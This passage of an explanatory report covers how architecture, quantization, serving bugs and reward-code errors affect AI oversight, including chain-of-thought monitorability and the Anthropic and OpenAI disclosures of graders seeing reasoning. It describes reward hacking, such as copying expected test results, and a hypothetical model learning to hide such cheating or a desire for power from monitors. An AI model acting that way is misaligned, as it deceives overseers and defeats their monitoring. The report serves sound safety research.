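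Zhu and colleagues nevertheless claim that looping improves safety. They report that Ouro's responses to a standard set of harmful requests became less harmful as the number of loops increased. They also report that its intermediate steps agreed better with its final outputs than written reasoning does. The first result shows that a design that hides reasoning can still improve behaviour. The second is weaker evidence for the design, because the intermediate guesses at the next token may lead consistently to the answer without showing a reader why the model chose it.

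### Whether losing the text would matter

Korbak and colleagues cite both Coconut and the looped model of Geiping and colleagues as threats to monitoring. They warn that such models might not need to write out any of their reasoning, which would limit oversight even if nobody trained them to hide anything. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also names latent reasoning as a change that could end readable reasoning. Other threats don't require a new architecture. For example, a penalty on long reasoning can make a model skip steps, and grading the reasoning, even because of a coding error, can teach it to write text that looks harmless.

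Written reasoning is already incomplete, so there is arguably less to lose than the warning implies. Korbak and colleagues concede much of this. A model can write harmless text while the harmful part of its reasoning takes place in its hidden states. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and a future model that knows about the monitor may hide its intentions. They therefore recommend CoT monitoring as an additional layer of safety and warn against treating a harmless-looking transcript as proof that the model behaved well.

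Even with an incomplete chain of thought, a monitor can catch a model planning something harmful if the plan takes many steps, because a transformer has to write out reasoning that long. Latent reasoning weakens the monitor most on these tasks. Without calling for a ban, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, and to document the decision when they release the model. They also suggest hybrids that keep part of the reasoning in text.

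### How OpenAI measured monitorability

How much a monitor gains from the text is a question for experiments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and tests it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
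- In process tests, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, the researchers can independently measure a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, gives the definition:

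g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model used a hint in 100 answers and ignored it in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, although half of its verdicts are right, and one that flips a coin for each answer scores about 0.25.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Most frontier models were fairly monitorable, but monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

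In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then stayed about the same, although some researchers had feared that such training would reduce it. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability.

Making a model larger can make it harder to monitor, because it does more computation per token and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of about 100. It found that, at equal capability, a small model that reasoned for a long time was often easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Using the small model takes more computation per answer and may sacrifice a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized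 one did not fit the trend. Looping also increases the computation per token, so it might reduce monitorability in the same way, but OpenAI did not test it.

OpenAI also found that asking a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint, improved monitorability and takes little extra compute. The improvement was largest when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. Most of the gain came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the follow-up, and the reply alone helped less. A fully latent model would not write out that reasoning, so a monitor would have only the reply.

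### Designs that make a model easier to interpret

Architecture can also make a model easier to understand. Researchers have tried hardest to remove an obstacle called superposition. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts, so looking at one neuron reveals little.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage this with an activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. They called it the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

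SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons in a layer, giving much larger shares to those with stronger inputs, and each neuron's input is multiplied by its share. If three neurons receive inputs of 5, 2 and 2, their shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so their outputs are about 4.5, 0.09 and 0.09. If all three receive 2, each outputs only 0.67. A concept concentrated in one neuron passes through almost intact, while one spread over many becomes weaker. Elhage and colleagues reported that, with this change, more neurons had a meaning people could readily recognise, with little or no loss in performance. Like Adam's tendency to favour single coordinates, this technical choice affected where a network stored its information, but this time the designers intended the effect.

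Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the weights themselves to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every optimizer step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at the start of training, then gradually fewer over the first half. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

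They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. At the same pre-training loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which supports the claim that the model uses that circuit to do it.

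The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar capability. Understanding the circuit let them predict an error on inputs they had not yet tried, which they could not have done from a benchmark score.

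*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of comparable capability. Making a model of fixed size sparser improves interpretability but worsens its loss. Making it larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, but the team has not preserved interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever reach the frontier. They hope instead to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translate between the two. In early tests, changing one readable signal in the sparse model shifted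 the ordinary model's output as expected.

Even at this size, the parts of more complex circuits often serve several purposes, and Gao and colleagues say circuit size is only a proxy for human understanding. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took about a day of a researcher's work.

### What a search on loss and speed would choose

An automated search that ranks architectures only by benchmark score and compute use will tend to select ones that hide reasoning over ones that reveal it.

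| Choice | Effect on score and cost | Effect on readability |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut instead of written reasoning, on ProsQA | Accuracy up 19.5 points, 71 percent fewer tokens | The written steps disappear |
| Looped layers | Matches ordinary models two to three times as large | More of the work happens before each token |
| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar capability | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
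| Smaller model that reasons for longer | More computation per answer, slightly less capability | Easier to monitor |

On ProsQA, a search would choose Coconut over written reasoning without any trade-off. On GSM8k, the choice depends on how much the developer values speed. If the search maximises accuracy minus λ times the number of tokens, Coconut wins when

34.1 − 8.2λ > 42.9 − 25.0λ

which holds when λ is greater than about 0.52. A developer who would give up more than about half a percentage point of accuracy to save one token would therefore get the model without written reasoning, even though nobody had decided to give up monitoring.

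A search that selects for low loss would not choose the weight-sparse model, because it needs far more compute than a dense model to reach the same loss and has a worse loss when given the same compute. Even among sparse models, such a search could favor ones that are harder to read, because Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

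A switch to latent reasoning is easier to notice than a change of learning rate, because the agent proposing it has to rewrite how the model generates text. A developer can therefore require human approval for any such change. The developer has to decide whether to approve it early, because replacing the architecture of a finished model usually means expensive retraining.

Developers may be able to repair a milder loss of readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models that had become harder to monitor because they had learned to compress their written reasoning. Further training recovered much of the lost monitorability while keeping a good part of the token savings. The method improves written reasoning, so it offers no obvious remedy for a model that reasons mostly in vectors.

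## Compression and faster serving code that change behaviour

After training a model, engineers compress it to fit on cheaper hardware and rewrite the software that runs it so that it answers faster. They don't intend either change to affect how the model behaves. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that people usually check only whether a compressed model is still capable, and assume that its refusals haven't changed.

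### Rounding and removing weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Language models usually use 16 bits per weight, so a 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the memory, but it allows only sixteen different values for each stored weight.

Suppose the sixteen values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so weights of 0.34, −0.26 and −0.06 become 0.3, −0.3 and −0.1. A tiny model multiplies three inputs by these weights, adds the results and refuses a request if the sum is above zero. For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, the original sum is 0.02, only just above zero, so the model refuses. The rounded sum is −0.1, so the compressed copy answers. For inputs of 2, 1 and 1, the original sum is further above zero, at 0.36, and the rounded sum is 0.2, so both versions refuse.

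With 8 bits there are 256 values, so the steps over the same range shrink to about 0.006. The three rounding errors then add up to at most 0.009, which is too little to reverse the first decision. Extreme values, such as those linked to Adam, make compression harder because they widen the range that the available values have to cover.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Both methods can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while harming rare cases. For example, blond men make up only 0.85 percent of the training set in the CelebA photographs. If they are equally rare in the test set, a hair-colour classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose at most 0.85 percentage points of accuracy.

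### What compressed image classifiers got wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of compression and compared their accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes affected |
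|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |

The paper tested each class at the 5 percent level, so about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone. The result for 16-bit weights is therefore little evidence of a real effect, but heavy pruning affected far more classes than chance would explain.

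When 90 percent of the networks' weights were pruned, their most common answer changed for about one test image in ten. These images were already difficult for the uncompressed networks, which got only 40 percent of a sample of them right. People who inspected such images found that 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of other images. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the images whose answers changed, so some of the changed answers may not have been mistakes.

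The group then looked at whether the errors fall on particular people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and pruned 95 percent of its weights. Accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. But the rate of wrongly labelling people blond rose by half for men, from 0.93 to about 1.4 percent, and by only 6 percent for women, from 4.1 to 4.4 percent. For older men it doubled. The opposite error, missing blond hair, rose more for women, from 19 to about 27 percent. The uncompressed network had already missed 63 percent of blond men, so pruning worsened an existing bias.

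Early results for language models were similar. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights each and tested them on eight properties, including fairness, privacy and ethics. The 4-bit copies were about as trustworthy as the originals, but the 3-bit copies were significantly worse in ways that ordinary benchmarks missed. Pruning half the weights of Llama 2 Chat lowered its ethics score by 15 to 40 points, depending on the method, but it also lowered its general knowledge score by 13 to 19 points, so a developer would have noticed that damage anyway.

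### Refusals in compressed chat models

Newer studies do not support a general rule that 4 bits are safe. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated how Llama-3.1-8B and compressed copies of it answered 1,067 risky questions. The original gave unsafe answers to 7.4 percent and a 4-bit copy to 7.8 percent, so that compression did practically no harm. A 2-bit copy made with another method gave unsafe answers to 13.5 percent, and a further 6.3 percent of its answers were gibberish or repetition.

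The best method also depended on the model. With a language model as judge, a 4-bit method called QUIK left Llama's safety score unchanged but lowered Mistral's by 8.4 points. Another method, AWQ, lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7. Kharinaev and colleagues cite an earlier study of Qwen models, in which social biases stayed largely the same but truthfulness dropped significantly at 2 bits.

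In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) studied six models with up to about 7 billion weights, looking for failures that a quality check would miss. A compressed copy counted as a hidden danger if its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points while the quality of its answers improved or fell by no more than two points.

| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals |
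|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is based on a language model's verdicts, while the hidden dangers are based on a separate measure of refusal, so the two do not match exactly. In the worst case, a small Llama model compressed with GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. The three 4-bit formats use about the same memory, so the number of bits does not determine whether a model still refuses.

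*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a milder example. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models tested, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent when compressed to 4 bits. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10 to 75 percent before any compression.

A model's refusal rate can stay almost the same while the prompts it refuses change. As a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in memory (the KV cache), and engineers can compress these too. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), storing them at 4 bits raised Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts from 37.5 to 38.4 percent. But the model answered 19 of the 120 prompts it had previously refused, and refused about 22 that it had previously answered. Gemma-2-9B lost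 0.4 percent of its refusals at 4 bits and 92 percent at 2 bits.

### Why the studies disagree

Kaya used three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to test whether such shifts come from the rounding itself or whether any disturbance of the same size would cause them. In 8-bit copies, the verdict changed for 3 to 10 percent of the prompts, but the overall rates did not change significantly. Changes to individual answers are weak evidence of harm, since even a harmless change produces many of them.

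The effect of 4-bit compression varied by model. The compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on these prompts. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the compressed Qwen model then produced harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The third model did not change significantly in either test.

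When Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the effect, and halving the errors roughly halved the change in Llama. The shift therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between models and compression methods. This would explain why audits of different copies give different results, and it means a good result for one copy is weak evidence about another. However, these were small open models, and the compressed models that leading developers serve may behave differently.

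### Three bugs in the software that serves Claude

Serving software can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first bug involved routing, which assigns each request to a server. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 percent, went to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to balance the load between servers, which sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages tended to go to the same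 wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight, until engineers undid the change on 2 September. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug or the next one affected.

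The third arose from an attempt to fix an older problem. The software computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, ran some operations in 32 bits to save time. Parts of the program could therefore give different results for which token was the most probable. For example, if one part computes a highest probability of 0.5012 and another rounds it to 0.5, a rule that keeps only tokens reaching the maximum discards the most probable token.

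Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that dealt with the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast method for finding the likeliest tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 until 4 September and probably Opus 3 until 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as well. It then switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

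Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and rare failures barely change an average. Even if every misrouted answer in the first weeks had been wrong, accuracy across all requests would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change.

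The postmortem describes worse answers and does not report a loss of refusals. It still weakens the argument that engineering faults show up as worse numbers, since users noticed these faults before the company's tests detected them.

### When training and serving software disagree

In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can affect the training itself. Developers usually generate a model's answers with fast serving software and update its weights with a separate training program. The two programs load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in kernels, the order of additions and numerical precision.

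Call the model as the training program computes it π, and the same model as the serving software runs it μ. To raise the average reward R, training should follow the gradient

E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)], with answers y drawn from π

But the answers come from μ, so the program is updating π with data from a slightly different model. The difference can build up over a long answer. If μ gives every token a probability 0.1 percent higher than π does, an answer of 1,000 tokens is about 2.7 times as likely under μ as under π. In practice, some of the errors cancel out.

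*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch between training and inference to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training. BF16 covers a huge range of numbers but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, whereas in FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is about 1.0010. A value of 1.003 therefore rounds to 1 in BF16 and to about 1.0029 in FP16.

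Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With the BF16 number format and a standard algorithm, accuracy peaked at 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. When they switched both the training and serving programs to FP16, accuracy reached about 99 percent. In a separate comparison, the mismatch between the two programs over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16. The switch takes only a few lines of code, though FP16's narrow range may cause trouble in extremely large models.

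Before this training, the model scored 29.9 percent on a maths competition with BF16 and 30.9 percent with FP16, so an ordinary benchmark would not have pointed to the number format. The mismatch was a better warning because it grew before each collapse.

In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) produced a similar collapse with compilation, a common way to speed up code. Compiling a program can merge several operations into one, which skips some of the rounding between them. Training was stable when they compiled both the serving and the training software or neither, but when they compiled only one, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

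They fixed the collapse by keeping intermediate numbers at higher precision in the part of the training program that encodes each token's position. This worked in all four models they tested and added only 0.9 to 2 percent to training computation in the three they timed. They kept BF16, so coarse rounding does not by itself make training unstable. Some mismatch between the two programs also remained, so they did not have to agree exactly.

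This kind of collapse supports the low-risk argument, because engineers can see it in the reward and restart from earlier weights. A smaller mismatch could bias training without causing a collapse, and neither study tested whether such a bias affects refusals or honesty.

### What a comparison of outputs would have caught

Engineers meant most of these serving changes not to change the model's behaviour, so they could have compared outputs directly instead of waiting for a benchmark score to fall.

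| Change | Meant to leave outputs the same? | Comparison that could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and load balancing | Yes | The same prompts sent through the live system and to a correctly configured server |
| Faster text generation on TPUs | Yes | Token probabilities before and after the change, on the same text |
| New code for choosing tokens | Mostly, apart from intended corrections | The likeliest tokens it finds, checked against an exact calculation |
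| Compiling only one of two programs | Yes | Token probabilities from both programs, for the same answers |
| Quantization or pruning | No, only roughly | Rates of refusal and error on the same prompts, also for rare groups |

An exact match is sometimes a realistic standard. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a chip multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times returns identical results. Results differ when, for example, the number of requests processed together changes the order of additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes kernels that fix this order, so that serving and training software produce identical results. Where such kernels are too slow, engineers can compare token probabilities and allow only differences as small as those between two correct versions.

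Compression always changes some outputs, so the model's behaviour before and after needs to be compared statistically. Of the 400 jailbreak prompts Kaya gave to Llama, 67 got a different verdict after 4-bit compression. The model stopped complying with 54 of them and started complying with 13. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely. Smaller shifts take more prompts to detect.

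The comparison also has to run under real conditions. A bug in Anthropic's method for finding the most likely tokens appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A single check on a test machine could easily have missed it.

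## Coding errors that let the reward see a model's reasoning

Even when people decide exactly what training should reward, a mistake in the program that calculates the reward can cause training to reward something else. In 2019, a bug led OpenAI to train a language model to write the kind of text that people had rated worst.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted a model that would continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy tone. People compared four continuations at a time and chose the best. A second model learned from their choices to give any continuation y of an excerpt x a score, r(x, y). The reward combined this score with a penalty:

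R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π is the model in training, ρ is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the model favours text that the original model would hardly ever have written, so it keeps the language natural. A model that maximises this reward writes each continuation with a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) e^(r/β)

A refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its results unchanged, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward R. That alone would have turned the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus, and the model would have written gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so unnatural text was still penalised. The model therefore learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible scores, as if −r had replaced r in the expression above.

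Suppose 20 percent of the original model's continuations are happy and score 1, 79 percent are neutral and score 0, and 1 percent are sexually explicit and score −1. Let β be 1/8. Correct code multiplies the weight of happy continuations by e⁸, or about 2,981, so they make up more than 99 percent of the output. With the sign reversed, the explicit continuations get that factor instead, and their share rises from 1 to 97 percent. Gibberish stays rare in both cases because the original model almost never wrote it.

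The real model behaved similarly. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop a run, much as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to halt production.

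The team had chosen the goal, the data and the rating instructions, but this did not prevent the failure. Anyone who read a few outputs could see that something was wrong, and running the old and new reward code on the same text would have revealed the error before training began. The errors that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were much harder to notice because they did not make the models' answers obviously worse.

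### Why developers hide the reasoning from the reward

Reinforcement learning makes every part of a high-scoring transcript more likely, including the chain of thought. If the reward depends only on the model's actions and answer, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good result. OpenAI argues that the model also learns it can write anything in its chain of thought without being punished. Monitors that look for admissions of misconduct depend on this freedom.

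Let c be the reasoning and a be the model's actions and answer. Developers who want to protect the reasoning need reward code for which

R(c, a) = R(c′, a)

for any two chains of thought c and c′. The reward code is certain to meet this condition if it never receives the reasoning.

For example, suppose a model passes the tests in a coding task by copying the expected results into its program. In one transcript the model states this in its reasoning, while in another it describes ordinary debugging. A grader that sees only the program, and doesn't detect the copying, gives both transcripts 8 out of 10. A grader that also sees the reasoning might give the first transcript 3 and the second 8. The model can then raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating. If it learns to stop mentioning it, the cheating continues and the monitor can no longer find evidence of it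 in the reasoning.

A very small coding mistake, such as giving the grader the whole transcript instead of only the final answer, could let the model's reasoning affect its reward. The program would still run normally and return plausible scores.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, disclosed that a "technical error" had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The error affected three groups of training environments, which covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude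 Sonnet 4.6.

In some of these environments, the reward code included preference models, which are trained to judge answers. Anthropic says the error would therefore have put some training pressure on the reasoning. In April 2026, it did not know whether this had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it in the text, or to keep information out of its reasoning.

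In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems as well as before. The model therefore did not seem to be hiding information in its choice of words, at least in maths. The test does not show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase cannot restore what the model never wrote down.

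Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an Alignment Forum article, disagreed about how much the exposure mattered. One argued that it probably had no effect, because the reward in an office task depends on whether the model completed the task, which should make its thoughts irrelevant. Another replied that developers often use a preference model to judge general conduct as well, and that even a grader scoring only the task might mark down a transcript in which the model says it intends to cheat.

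Whether this error can change the reward depends on the type of reward code. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward whatever the reasoning contains, even if it receives the reasoning by mistake. A language model that grades by reading the whole transcript may give a different reward because of the reasoning. Anthropic does not say how the 8 percent divides between the two types, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of Mythos Preview's episodes in which the error could have changed the reward.

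*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also lists earlier cases. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to the reward in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research argues that after finding the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that the same kind of mistake could not happen again.

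Before training, Anthropic checked environments for ways to earn reward by cheating and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It found and fixed numerous problems this way, but it has not measured how many the checks miss. Anthropic concluded that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose a significant risk with a model of this capability, but said that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

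Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority. The lapse is therefore weak evidence about how carefully Anthropic handles the safeguards it does rely on.

### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. But on 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. The community post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* lists affected models including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. Outside specialists had not been able to tell from the models' behaviour that anything was wrong.

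Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training grades the chain of thought. When OpenAI scanned earlier training runs with this system, it found that some language-model graders whose scores contributed to the reward had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5 percent of episodes. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publication.

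OpenAI then looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions.
- It measured monitorability during the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
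- It ran experiments to see how much grading of the reasoning it takes to change what a model writes. In several experiments, the amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any released model had.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the affected models. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect.

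### How a weak effect could escape the tests

The comparison between graders could easily miss a small effect. For example, two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3 percent of episodes because their instructions differ slightly, which would make it hard to detect whether access changes the verdict in another 1 percent. Redwood Research therefore considers a 1 percent effect compatible with OpenAI's evidence.

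One percent of 1.5 percent is 1.5 in 10,000 episodes. OpenAI has not published the size of the run, but Redwood guesses that it might have covered ten trillion tokens, in which case the affected part would contain up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks it plausible that even this fraction is more reinforcement learning than researchers used in almost any published study of how such training damages monitorability.

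An effect can also be rare but strong. Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of its chains of thought, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those cases. The reasoning then changes the reward in 1.5% × 0.1% of episodes, or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Over a long training run, the model could learn never to mention this desire, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

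OpenAI's monitorability score might not change in this scenario. It covers behaviour such as using a hint or cheating on a coding task, and a model could still be open about that after it stops mentioning its wish for power. OpenAI's experiments on the amount of grading have the same limitation. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions might disappear at a different rate.

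The loss would also be hard to notice because it concerns what a model mentions. Redwood thinks a monitor would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do damage. Developers would mainly lose an early sign that the model has bad aims. Redwood gives a personal estimate of about 3 percent for the chance that the error suppressed such evidence. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario involving a desire for power unlikely but could not share their reasons.

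Redwood suggests a more informative measurement. OpenAI could take the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, and divide it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. If the reasoning accounts for 1/10,000 of the variation, measured this way, then training on N episodes should change the reasoning about as much as training on

N / 10,000

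episodes in which nothing but the reasoning affected the reward. For a billion episodes, that would be 100,000. Redwood expects this proportion to hold for simple training methods with a small learning rate, but knows of no strong evidence on whether it holds in practice.

The findings are also less reassuring to readers who distrust OpenAI. Redwood notes that OpenAI stated some conclusions without giving the evidence and kept the scale of the training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood finds the case reasonable if the missing information is favourable, but unconvincing to a reader who assumes OpenAI chose what to report to reassure people.

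### How many samples an audit needs

Reading a random sample of what the reward code receives is a simple way to look for exposed reasoning. If the error affects a share p of episodes, the probability that n random samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Redwood Research suggests that 100 samples would probably have been enough to find Anthropic's larger error. If an error affects 8 percent of samples, the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. To have a 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects a small fraction p of samples, an auditor needs about 3/p random samples.

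| Share of episodes affected | Example | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
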